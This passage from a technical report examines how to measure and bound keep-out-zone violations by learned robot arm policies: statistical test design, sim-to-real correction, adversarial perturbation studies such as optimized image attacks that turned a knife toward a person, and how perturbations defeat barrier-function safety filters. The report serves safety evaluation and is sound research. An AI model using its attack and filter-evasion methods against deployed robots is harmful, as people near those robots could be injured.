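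This compares only the scale of the two rates, because they count different events. A performance level describes how reliably the control system performs a safety function, according to the standard's definition as quoted by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. Suppose a scanner cuts the motor power when the arm comes too close to a hand. A dangerous failure occurs if a faulty relay leaves the power on. A policy that steers the cup toward the hand only creates the situation that the scanner is there to handle, so the stop function could meet level d even if the policy did this every hour.

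DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, describes how engineers establish these levels by calculation rather than by waiting for failures. They estimate the frequency of failures from the expected life of components and the share of faults that the system detects, then add up the figures for the subsystems. Such estimates don't apply to a policy that reliably misjudges one kind of vase, because no component has worn out. The standard treats mistakes in design and programming separately, through requirements on the development process. According to DGUV, the standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

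Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating three million hours. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained their policy on about 5,500 hours of simulated motion, which took around 12 hours on one desktop graphics card. At that speed, three million hours would take about nine months on one card or nine days on thirty. A VLA would be much slower, since it needs rendered camera images and a far larger network. Even unlimited computing power would give a precise failure rate only for the simulator.

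### Episodes as the unit of evidence

The rule of three is not valid for individual steps, because consecutive steps are not independent. Applied to the 20,000 steps in 50 clean episodes of 400 steps, it would put the per-step violation rate below 0.015%. Policy B, the earlier example that spends one episode in a hundred entirely inside the zone, has a per-step rate of 1%, about 67 times that bound. If its bad episodes occur at random, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 episodes without a violation. Unless the tester knows how long violations last, the only safe bound on the per-step rate is the per-episode bound, 5.8%.

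Repeated episodes in the same scene cause a similar error. Suppose a tester draws 50 scenes from $P$ and runs each six times, for 300 clean episodes. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, the repeats are identical and the bound is 5.8%, not 1%. If the policy samples its actions, the repeats add some information. With $S$ scenes, $r$ runs in each, and a correlation $\rho$ between runs in the same scene, the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise average is

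$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S\,r}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 episodes count as only about 86 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3.4%. But the tester can't estimate the correlation after a clean test, because all the outcomes are the same. A cautious tester therefore counts scenes instead of episodes. In SafeStage, each policy attempted a task ten times in each of three fixed scenes. If all thirty episodes were clean, that would be only three clean scenes. Even if those scenes were a random sample, they could not rule out violations in 63% of all scenes.

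He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 starting scenes in LIBERO. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole scenes with all their runs, so that 6,000 runs didn't count as 6,000 different starts. Their method reduced the task failure rate by 0.47 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.82. When they resampled whole tasks instead, which allows for similarities between scenes of the same task, the interval widened to 0.07–0.98.

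What counts as one sample depends on the claim. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects tested, not runs. A hundred passes by one vase show little about vases in general. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, has to count a whole run as one sample, because each job starts from the state the last one left. Real trials can also lack independence because they share an operator, a camera position or a long session on the same warm motors.

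### What the distribution covers

A confidence bound accounts for sampling error under $P$, but not for a badly chosen $P$. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. In two rounds of simulation, the same scripted controller made a Franka arm pick up and place objects under conditions that varied in eight ways, including friction, object weight and the number of obstacles. With conditions spread evenly over their ranges, it succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 episodes. In another 10,000, concentrated where the first round had shown success rates between 30% and 70%, it succeeded in 63.9%. The pooled success rate of 48.6% depends on the decision to make the two samples equal in size.

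When test values are spread evenly over a range, the share that falls in any part of it depends on the scale. Kim spread friction coefficients evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 1.2, so half the objects had a coefficient below about 0.24. On a linear scale, only 17% would have been below that value.

A test under $P$ can still support a claim about another distribution $Q$ if the tester can limit how far they differ. If no scene is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

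$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\left[\frac{Q(\delta)}{P(\delta)}\, v(\delta)\right] \le c\,R_P$$

With $c = 5$, a bound of 1% under the test distribution becomes 5% in the kitchen. Realistic values of $c$ can be much larger. In the earlier example with four scene parameters, a careless table setter made the dangerous combination a thousand times as common. If the kitchen contains scenes that $P$ never produces, no $c$ is large enough. The 6.3% collision rate in LIBERO-Safety is for that benchmark's rearranged scenes, and nobody has measured how often similar layouts occur in homes.

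### Sampling near the failures

When violations are rare, most random episodes reveal little. He et al. tested a simulated walking robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester needs, on average, about 2,800 random episodes to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

RoboGate's second round responds to this problem by concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. Kim used both rounds to fit a model of where the controller fails. In that model, an object weighing 0.5 kilograms needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56 for an even chance of success, and one weighing 1 kilogram needs about 0.82. An engineer could use the model to keep heavy, slippery objects away from the robot. To calculate a failure rate from it, the engineer would also need to know how often each kind of object arrives.

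Importance sampling, the oversampling and reweighting that Uesato and colleagues used, keeps that connection to $P$. If the tester draws scenes from a distribution $q$ that favors dangerous ones, and $y_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{R}_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\delta_i)\,y_i, \qquad w(\delta) = \frac{P(\delta)}{q(\delta)}$$

Suppose the vase stands close to the arm's usual route in 1% of scenes under $P$. The tester draws half of 300 episodes from those scenes and half from $P$ as a whole. A scene with the vase close by is then 50.5 times as likely as under $P$, so it gets a weight of about 0.02, and every other scene gets a weight of 2. If the arm enters the zone in 60 episodes, always with the vase close by, the estimated rate is 0.4%. Drawing all 300 episodes from $P$ would have produced about one violation, too few for a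 useful estimate.

The method depends on the tester's guess about which scenes are dangerous. A single violation with the vase farther away would add 0.67 percentage points to the estimate, more than the other 60 violations combined. Drawing half the episodes from $P$ at least limits the weights to 2. Otherwise, a violation in a scene the tester had thought harmless could have a very large weight, or the test might never include that scene.

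Dietrich and colleagues derive a bound for such weighted results. If $\bar{Z}$ is the estimate, $\hat{V}$ the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and $W$ the largest possible weight, then with confidence $1 - \beta$ the true rate is at most

$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

One test used a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights and had a true failure rate of about 1.37%. With a million episodes and a permitted error of one in a million, the weighted method gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random sampling.

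The last term makes this bound a poor choice for small tests. In the vase example, it adds 5.8 percentage points to an estimate of 0.4%. If a test finds no failures, the first two terms are zero and the last is about $17/N$ at 95% confidence, nearly six times the $3/N$ from plain random sampling. Importance sampling is therefore better for measuring a failure rate when the tester can find failures than for proving that the rate is tiny when the tester finds none.

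He et al. also applied importance sampling to a real arm that placed a banana on a plate. They ran 50 trials, favoring scenes that a small network had rated as risky. Because the importance weights varied so much, the effective sample size was only 12.4. Their system failed in an estimated 3.7% of attempts, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. Its advantage over the closest alternative was 4.8 percentage points, but the interval for that advantage ran from zero to 9.9. The trials recorded task failures and did not measure clearance.

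### From the simulator to a real arm

Results can differ greatly even between two simulators. Kim fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on a LIBERO suite, where it then succeeded in 97.65% of episodes. The same trained policy failed in all 68 of RoboGate's industrial scenarios, which run in a different simulator. Kim blames the change of simulator and reports keeping the camera, instruction and starting conditions fixed. But the industrial scenarios include deliberately difficult cases, so the simulator probably isn't responsible for the whole drop.

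Developers often defend a simulator by showing that it ranks policies correctly. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that generates the camera images a robot would see, and its ranking of eight policies closely matched one from real robots. A correct ranking helps in choosing between policies, but a simulator could rank every policy correctly while reproducing only half of each one's violations. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports that a similar system's results had a correlation of 0.71 with real task progress, yet the simulated robot tended to get further than the real one. Simulated violations may match real ones much less closely, as they did in Peng and colleagues' comparison with a real Franka arm.

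Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. They recreate each real scene in the simulator and run the policy in both. If $y_i$ is the real result in scene $i$, $f_i$ its simulated counterpart, and $f_j$ the result in one of $N$ additional simulated scenes, one version of their estimate is

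$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the simulated arm enters the zone in 20 of 1,000 episodes, a rate of 2%. In 60 scenes run both in simulation and on the real arm, the real arm enters the zone three times and the simulated arm once. Adding the difference, 2 in 60 or 3.3 percentage points, to the simulated rate gives an estimate of 5.3% for the real arm.

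Badithela and colleagues scored progress on pick-and-place tasks rather than violations. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated evaluations to 60 paired ones narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cut the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25% compared with testing on the robot alone. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. With easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator didn't help.

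More simulation can't remove the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from the real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) criticizes such methods for this reason, since simulated data are plentiful and real data are scarce. This limitation matters most when violations are rare. The real violation rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of scenes in which the real arm enters the zone and the simulated one doesn't. If 60 pairs of real and simulated runs include no such scene, that share could still be as high as 4.9%. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 pairs with no such scene, and 300 real runs without a violation would bound the real rate at 1% without a simulator.

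## What adversarial tests of robot arms have found

Random tests can miss a rare scene in which an arm enters a keep-out zone every time, so some researchers search for harmful changes instead. They have rotated objects, moved lights, reshaped plugs, put boxes on tables and altered camera images. Most of these experiments count failed tasks, which is a poor substitute for counting zone entries because an arm can hit a protected vase and still deliver a cup, or avoid the vase and run out of time. The clearest comparison of safety violations under random and adversarial changes comes from simulated cars, drones and walking robots.

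### Rotated objects, lighting and pictures

In Eva-VLA, Liu, Ruan and colleagues draw random and optimized changes from the same ranges, so the two results are comparable. They vary an object's rotation, the lighting, or the position of a picture on the table, excluding lighting so bright or dark that the camera sees nothing. For the optimized changes, a search program tries 10 candidates in each of 50 rounds. The tests use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, with 50 attempts per task.

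The table gives the share of tasks that each policy failed, averaged over the four suites. In each pair, the first figure is for random changes and the second for optimized ones.

| Policy | Unchanged scenes | Rotated object | Lighting | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
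| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4.0% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

How much a random test misses depends on the kind of change. Random rotations raise $\pi_{0.5}$'s failure rate from 4% to 35%, so a random test is enough to show that rotated objects are a problem. Random pictures raise it only to 12%, so a random test would miss that some positions lead to failure almost half the time. Lighting changes have little effect on this policy, whether random or adversarial.

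The search adjusts a probability distribution over changes rather than a single change. The 86% is an average over many similar rotations, so an individual rotation could be worse.

None of these figures measures how often an arm entered a keep-out zone. The search does not target zone entries, because its score rewards actions that differ from those in the unchanged scene and adds a large bonus if the task fails. If a change sent the elbow through the zone around the vase but the cup still reached the tray, the score would not include that bonus. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried all three kinds of change on a real arm and saw jerky, oscillating motion as well as failures. Such motion could easily carry an arm into a zone, but they did not measure clearance.

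After the adversarial training mentioned earlier, $\pi_{0.5}$ still failed 56.8% of tasks under optimized rotations. The training roughly halved the failure rate for pictures, from 45.5% to 24.3%, and for lighting, from 12.3% to 6.3%.

### Altered shapes and added obstacles

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the shape of the object the robot handles. Their program moved selected points on the object's surface, held others fixed, and searched for shapes that made a policy fail in simulation. They then 3D-printed some of those shapes and had real arms handle them.

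One policy inserted an ordinary USB plug in 90% of attempts. With two reshaped plugs, its success rate on hardware fell to 22.5% and 55% (40 attempts per shape), fairly close to the simulated rates of 25% and 45%. In a separate grasping test with 20 attempts per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. Training the insertion policy on each reshaped plug in simulation raised its success rate on hardware to 90% for the first plug and 82.5% for the second.

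This work also has a random baseline, but unlike Eva-VLA's, it tries many random shapes for each object and keeps the worst. On 22 simulated household objects, the guided search cut grasping success by an average of 76.3% relative to the original shapes, and the random search cut it by 65.1%. The gap looks small because both figures describe the worst shape found for each object. The comparison therefore measures how much the guidance helped, not how a typical random shape would affect the policy.

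In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) leave the object as it is and add one, three or five boxes as obstacles, each 5 centimeters wide, to simulated scenes with a Franka arm. Every box must stay at least 10 centimeters from the arm's starting posture and from the goal. The optimized positions block the space that the arm would occupy in many of its possible postures, and they are chosen without running the policy under test.

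$\pi_{0.5}$ reached the goal in 58.4% of runs with three boxes in random positions, and in 14.2% when the positions were optimized. With five boxes, it succeeded in 52.2% of runs with random positions and in none with optimized positions.

Conventional motion planners also failed in every run with five optimized boxes. Each planner had only five seconds and one attempt, so a route may still have existed, but it would be unfair to blame a learned policy for not finding one. The planners reported failure when they found no route. The learned policies could have stopped, but they often slowed down near a box, drifted into it, and then swung back and forth or got stuck.

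That drift into contact is the closest thing to a zone violation in these obstacle experiments. Tang and colleagues report observing this pattern but give no rate. If they had recorded clearance in the same runs, they could have separated the episodes in which the arm halted safely from those in which it pushed into a box.

### Violations near a person

Safety violations are the main measure in a study by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*. They define three classes with reference to ISO/TS 15066:

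- A critical violation occurs when a robot using a dangerous tool comes closer to a person than a set distance.
- A dangerous violation occurs when the arm or an object moves too fast, or the gripper releases something too early.
- A risky violation occurs when the arm touches a forbidden object.

The first class is a keep-out zone with a fixed radius. For each class, the team built three simulated scenes with a Franka arm, such as cutting an apple with a knife near a person. They tested two learned policies, ACT and Baku, in 20 runs per scene. The adversary altered the camera images within a fixed limit and left the physical scene unchanged.

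The paper's introduction gives average violation rates of 52% for the critical class, 67% for the dangerous class and 50% for the risky class, but averaging the scene-by-scene results in its main table gives about 72%, 52% and 50%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the first two classes may have been swapped and one figure mistyped. Rates for single scenes range from 10% to 100%, so the averages depend heavily on which scenes the team built.

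A bigger difficulty is that Huang and colleagues report no violation rate for the same policies with unaltered images or with random noise of the same size. Without the rate for unaltered images, a reader can't tell how many of the violations the attack caused. Some could have happened without it, since the policies in SafeStage broke a safety condition in 69.7% of episodes with no adversary, although those scenes were designed to provoke violations.

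In the test closest to a random baseline, the adversary altered the images to push the arm in a direction chosen in one of three ways. Violations occurred in 10% of runs when the direction was random, 30% when it was toward the person, and 50% when a trained network chose it. The adversary optimized the images even when the direction was random, so the 10% figure does not measure the effect of random noise. If each figure rests on 20 runs, the 95% Wilson intervals are 3% to 30% for the random direction and 30% to 70% for the trained network. Using the network probably causes more violations than choosing a direction at random, but how many more is unclear.

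Huang and colleagues also tested a real UR3 arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the knife turned toward a nearby person and approached them. The team had altered recorded video, computed the resulting actions and replayed them on the arm, so the policy was not responding to live images. They give no distances for these trials, so it is unclear how many would count as zone entries.

Other papers use better controls. In *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), random noise of up to 4/255 of each pixel's range (about 1.6%) gave an average task failure rate of 24%, and optimized noise with the same limit gave a substantially higher rate. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) compares an adversarial patch with a patch of random content of the same size and position, to check whether blocking part of the view would have the same effect. Another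 control in that paper pushes the actions off course by the same amount as the attack at each step, but in a random direction.

Readers also have to check that attacks called adversarial were found by a search. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) describes "adversarial attacks" on a simulated walking robot's observations, but the attacks are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, which makes them random perturbations in this report's terms.

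### Safety cost under random and adversarial noise

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured safety violations with no noise, random noise and adversarial noise. The policies learned by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit. The robots were a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the running task, each robot had to go as fast as possible between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the circling task, it had to follow a circle without leaving a safe region smaller than the circle.

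The cost goes up by one for every step the robot is out of bounds, and in the running task by one more if it is also too fast. The noise changes each sensor reading the policy receives by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others, but it doesn't change the robot's true position. The table gives the average cost per episode for policies trained without noise, over 50 episodes with each of five random seeds. The cost limit in training was 5.

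| Robot and task | No noise | Random noise | Noise that changes the action most | Noise that maximizes cost | Noise that maximizes reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, running | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
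| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The circling ant would have passed a test with only random noise, which raised its cost from 4.5 to 4.9, still under the limit. Noise of the same size chosen to maximize reward raised the cost to 80.6. The running car exceeded the limit even with random noise. Its cost with adversarial noise was 184 in an episode of 200 steps, 11 times its cost with random noise.

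The noise that maximizes reward is especially relevant to robot arms because it makes a policy both more dangerous and more successful. The running car's reward rose from 561 to 625 as it broke its safety limits. A tester who counted only task failures, as in Eva-VLA, would have recorded an improvement. The equivalent for an arm is an unsafe success, such as delivering the cup sooner by cutting through the zone around the vase.

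The noise in the third column was chosen to change the car's actions as much as possible. It lowered the car's reward to 501, but the safety cost was almost zero, far below the cost with random noise. An adversary that is very good at disrupting a task can therefore be useless for finding safety violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that a robot earning less reward may also stay further from the risky regions.

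Training with random noise reduced the running car's cost under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under the cost-maximizing noise stayed at 184. Training against the cost-maximizing noise brought both costs to zero, but it lowered the reward without noise from 561 to 506.

In a follow-up, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked policies that Liu, Guo and colleagues had released, along with one for a simulated road vehicle. Their adversary had no access to the policies' internals and learned from 20 recordings of each policy's normal behavior and from practice in a matching environment. It caused more safety cost than every other method with the same access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and noise limit. In 7 of those 12, it also caused more than methods that could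 use the policy's internal estimates of reward and cost, so full access evidently doesn't guarantee that a search will find the worst case.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues also warn that the total cost of an episode can mislead. It equals the per-step violation rate multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that makes a robot crash early can produce a lower total than a milder one. When episode lengths change, they report the per-step rate as well. This may explain why, for the circling drone, the cost-maximizing noise caused less cost than noise that merely changed the action. The drone's reward also fell from 707 to 153, which would fit an early crash.

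Neither study includes a robot arm. As of December 2026, no published study seems to measure how often an arm enters a keep-out zone under both random and adversarial changes of the same size. Eva-VLA tests both kinds of change but counts task failures rather than violations. Huang and colleagues count violations but have no random baseline. Peng and colleagues count violations in altered scenes but don't search for the worst alteration.

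Existing methods would be enough to run the missing experiment. A tester could keep Eva-VLA's ranges, use the smallest clearance in each episode as the score that guides the search, and run the same policy in unchanged, randomly changed and optimized scenes. Publishing the per-step and per-episode violation rates for all three would show how much of the danger a random test misses.

### What a search proves

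If a developer claims that an arm never enters the zone around the vase under any change in a perturbation set $D$, one violation under a change in $D$ refutes the claim, no matter how many random episodes had no violations. A single violation doesn't refute a claim about averages, such as a violation rate below 1% in randomly drawn scenes.

The highest violation rate that a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate $R_D$. The same holds for task failures, so the worst rotations could make $\pi_{0.5}$ fail more often than the 86% found.

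A tester should still check a discovered violation before relying on it. The change has to lie inside $D$, and the violation has to recur when the tester reruns the scene. The violation also has to come from the arm's behavior rather than a simulator error. A search that tries thousands of scenes may well find one in which the physics engine reports a contact that didn't happen, like the PhysX error described earlier. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem for some of their shapes by printing them and testing them on real arms.

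A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the arm may be safe or the search may be weak. Several of the experiments above would have given false reassurance if the researchers had stopped at their first method:

- The running car had a cost of 0.04 under one adversary and 184 under another with the same noise limit.
- A running drone trained with random noise had a cost of 0.04 under the cost-maximizing adversary, which looks like a clean result. The reward-maximizing adversary raised its cost to 33.
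- With three boxes placed by an earlier search method, OpenVLA still succeeded in 18.8% of runs. With three boxes placed by Tang and colleagues' method, it never did.
- When Huang and colleagues prepared their attack on a substitute policy, without access to the one under test, the violation rate was 10% instead of 50%.

A report of a failed search therefore needs to show how strong the search was by stating what it was designed to maximize, how many episodes it ran, and what information it had about the policy. The most useful evidence is how well the search finds faults that the tester already knows about, such as the flaws that Huck and colleagues deliberately built into six workplaces.

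Suppose a tester thinks $D$ is equally likely to contain a violation or not. If a search that finds 90% of planted faults finds nothing in $D$, the probability of a violation falls from 50% to 9%. If a search that finds only 20% of planted faults finds nothing, the probability falls only to 44%. These figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

The lighting results for $\pi_{0.5}$ have the same problem to a lesser degree. The search raised the failure rate only to 12%, but it reached 89% for OpenVLA on the suite of long tasks, so it can find harmful lighting. This is evidence, though not proof, that $\pi_{0.5}$ copes well with changes in light.

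Testing a grid of changes can prove that no permitted change causes a violation, but only if the outcome varies smoothly between grid points. Suppose the vase may stand anywhere within 10 centimeters of its usual place, and the policy and simulator are deterministic. A square grid with 2-centimeter spacing covers that area with fewer than 100 positions, and no permitted position is more than 14.2 millimeters from a tested one. Suppose also that moving the vase by 1 millimeter never changes the smallest clearance in the episode by more than 3 millimeters. If every tested position has a clearance of at least 43 millimeters, no permitted position can cause a violation.

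The smoothness assumption can fail for a learned policy. The policy might pass the vase on the left for one position and on the right for another a millimeter away, and the clearance can jump where the policy switches sides. Each additional variable also multiplies the number of grid points.

Liu, Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound that depends on a similar assumption. If an adversary alters a single observation by at most $\epsilon$, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

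$$2L\epsilon\left(p\,C + \frac{\gamma\, C}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $L$ limits how far the policy's distribution of actions can shift per unit of change in the observation, $C$ is the largest cost of one step, $p$ is the highest probability that any action leads directly to an unsafe state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about $20L$. The total discounted cost can never exceed 200, so the bound is informative only when $L$ is below 10. Li and colleagues list certified robustness over whole trajectories among the open problems for VLAs.

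### Whether the worst cases are plausible

One objection to adversarial tests is that they may find conditions no robot will ever meet, and a result from Eva-VLA supports it. Liu, Ruan and colleagues searched for rotations that made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail, then made the resulting distribution up to ten times wider. On one suite, the failure rate fell from 98% to 18%, the same as with random rotations. They conclude that the policy is vulnerable to particular configurations rather than to variation in general. The result also suggests that those configurations fill only a small part of the permitted range, so random draws would seldom produce them.

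Angles that make up a small part of the range may still be common in a kitchen. If a tester samples angles uniformly, few samples will leave a cup lying flat on its side, but most cups that get knocked over end up that way.

Testers can also tighten the limits and see whether the failures remain. Goel and colleagues did this by capping the average distance that their program could move the selected points on an object. The cap reduced the relative drop in grasping success from 76.3% to 58.3%, and the drop for one plug-insertion policy from 74% to 61%. For a drawer-opening policy, the drop shrank from 99% to 45%, so much of that effect had depended on large changes of shape. Serious failures remained in all three tasks, which suggests that bizarre objects are not the only ones that cause trouble.

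Dust or glare would hardly ever produce the exact pixel changes used in the ANNIE experiments, so somebody would have to introduce them deliberately. Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker could do this through a tampered camera, the robot's memory, or the network if the robot sends its images to a remote server over public Wi-Fi. For a robot that processes its images on board with trusted parts, these violation rates are little help in predicting everyday accidents.

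The obstacle experiments show how unlikely an accidental worst case can be. Tang and colleagues needed between 4 and 5 boxes in optimized positions to stop the conventional planners from ever finding a route, but between 39 and 93 in random positions. Five boxes left on a table by chance will almost never block every route. The adversarial test is still useful because it shows what a learned policy does when it can't find a way through. An arm that drifts into a box instead of stopping may do the same when ordinary clutter blocks its usual path, which testers can check with random scenes.

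## Safety filters and the assumptions behind their proofs

Unlike a search, a mathematical proof covers every disturbance in a perturbation set, so it can confirm that none of them makes the arm enter a keep-out zone. Proving this directly for a VLA is still an open problem, so researchers prove it for a safety filter instead. The proof holds whatever the policy proposes, because it concerns only the actions that the filter lets through.

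### The barrier condition

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the arm is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the zone. The clearance $c$ is the simplest example. The filter limits how fast it may shrink:

$$\dot{c} \ge -\alpha c$$

Here $\dot{c}$ is the rate of change of the clearance and $\alpha$ is a constant the designer chooses. The approach speed is $-\dot{c}$, so it may not exceed $\alpha$ times the clearance. With a clearance of 10 centimeters and an $\alpha$ of 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.2 meters per second. At 5 centimeters the limit is 0.1 meters per second, and at the edge of the zone it is zero.

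The fastest approach that the condition allows is $\dot{c} = -\alpha c$, which gives

$$c(t) = c(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

This approaches zero without reaching it. An arm that starts 10 centimeters away still has 1.4 centimeters of clearance after one second and about 2 millimeters after two. If the arm starts inside the zone, the same inequality requires it to move out. At a clearance of minus 2 centimeters, it has to retreat at 4 centimeters a second or more. *VLPSA* relies on this during a grasp, when the object becomes part of the protected geometry while still touching the table.

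The condition can also allow for sensing errors. If the measured clearance of 10 centimeters could be wrong by 3 centimeters, the true clearance might be only 7, so the filter has to cut the speed limit from 0.2 to 0.14 meters a second. The proof then covers every error of up to 3 centimeters, whether random or chosen by an adversary, without any assumption about how likely each error is.

A filter normally changes the policy's action as little as possible. Suppose the cup is 5 centimeters from the zone and the policy moves it at 0.25 meters a second, at 45 degrees to the direction of the vase. Its velocity toward the vase is 0.18 meters a second, above the limit of 0.1. The filter reduces that velocity to 0.1 and leaves its sideways velocity unchanged, so the cup moves past the vase instead of stopping.

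The filter protects the whole arm by applying one inequality to each monitored point. The calculation stays fast because each inequality is linear in the joint speeds. VLPSA handles almost 1,400 of them in about 1.4 milliseconds.

### How a perturbation can break the proof

The proof assumes that the zone's actual location matches the one the filter uses, that the arm moves as commanded, that the filter checks often enough, and that a safe action always exists. A perturbation can make any of these assumptions false.

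The location of the zone depends on perception. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, the filter that Zhen and colleagues used as a baseline. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, a detector finds it in the camera image, and depth readings turn it into a cloud of points. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the center as outliers and fits an ellipsoid around the main cluster of the rest. The theorem assumes that this ellipsoid encloses the obstacle. If the obstacle is a vase with a long handle, the discarded points could be the handle, and a change in lighting could make the detector pick the wrong object. An error allowance covers only errors up to its limit, so if the filter allows for 3 centimeters and the real error is 5, the arm can end up 2 centimeters inside the zone while still satisfying the filter's condition.

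A filter that limits speed also needs an arm that can slow down in time. Hu and colleagues use a constant of 10 per second, which would let an arm approach at 0.5 meters per second until it is 5 centimeters from the zone. At the braking rate used earlier, 1.67 meters per second squared, that arm needs 7.5 centimeters to stop, so it would go 2.5 centimeters into the zone. With a constant of 2 per second, the arm starts slowing down 25 centimeters away and can brake hard enough to stay within the speed limit.

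A push or a heavier cup can also make the arm move differently from its command. If the disturbance adds at most $d$ to the approach speed, the clearance can't fall below $-d/\alpha$. If $d$ is 2 centimeters per second and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the violation is at most 1 centimeter, which an extra centimeter of margin would cover.

Between checks the arm keeps its last permitted speed, so an arm moving straight at the vase can use up a fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ of its clearance. With $\alpha = 2$ and checks every 50 milliseconds, that is 10%. If the filter checked once every 0.8 seconds, which is how long one policy described earlier moves on a single observation, an arm 10 centimeters away could travel 16 centimeters and finish 6 centimeters inside the zone. Filters therefore run faster than policies. Tölle and colleagues give 15 actions a second from the policy and 60 updates a second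 from the filter as typical. On real hardware, VLPSA queries the policy 10 times a second and runs the filter 150 times a second. But a fast filter can still use old data. VLPSA's laser scanners deliver at most 20 readings a second, so a walking person can move 8 centimeters between readings.

Standing still always satisfies the barrier condition if the zone is stationary and the arm starts outside it, but not always if the zone moves. If a hand approaches at speed $w$, the arm's approach speed may be at most $\alpha c - w$. With a clearance of 10 centimeters and a hand moving at 1.6 meters a second, the arm would have to retreat at 1.4 meters a second. *VLPSA* acknowledges that a fast obstacle can require more speed than the robot has, in which case no action satisfies the condition.

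### Margins that grow as evidence ages

A filter can allow for old readings by enlarging the zone, much as the protective separation distance allows for reaction time. If the last reading is $a$ seconds old and a person moves at no more than $w$, the zone's radius must grow by $wa$.

An object's classification can also go out of date. Suppose a vision-language model takes half a second to decide whether the object on the table is a box or a hand, and the designer wants a keep-out radius of 3 centimeters for a box and 15 for a hand. Always using 15 centimeters may block the only route past a box that never moves. Using the latest classification lets the arm pass the box, but if a hand replaces the box just after the camera takes an image, the hand has only 3 centimeters of protection until the model classifies a later image. An adversary who knew the timing would send the hand at exactly that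 moment.

One compromise is to let the estimated probability of a hand drift from the latest verdict, $p_v$, toward a cautious value, $p_0$:

$$p(a) = p_0 + (p_v - p_0)\,e^{-a/\tau}, \qquad r(a) = 3\text{ cm} + 12\text{ cm} \times p(a)$$

With $p_0 = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.5$ seconds, a confident "box" verdict gives a radius of 3 centimeters at age zero, 7.6 after half a second and 10.1 after two seconds. The age has to count from the moment the camera took the picture. If the verdict arrives half a second later and the age counts from then, the filter starts with a radius of 3 centimeters when it should use 7.6.

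This rule shortens the dangerous period but doesn't restore the proof, because a hand that arrives right after the picture is taken still gets a zone that is too small. The rule also shrinks the radius after a "hand" verdict, from 15 centimeters toward 10.2, even though nobody has checked that the hand has gone. To get a guarantee, the designer would have to limit how wrong a verdict can be or keep the full radius around anything the model hasn't just cleared.

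### Results on SafeLIBERO

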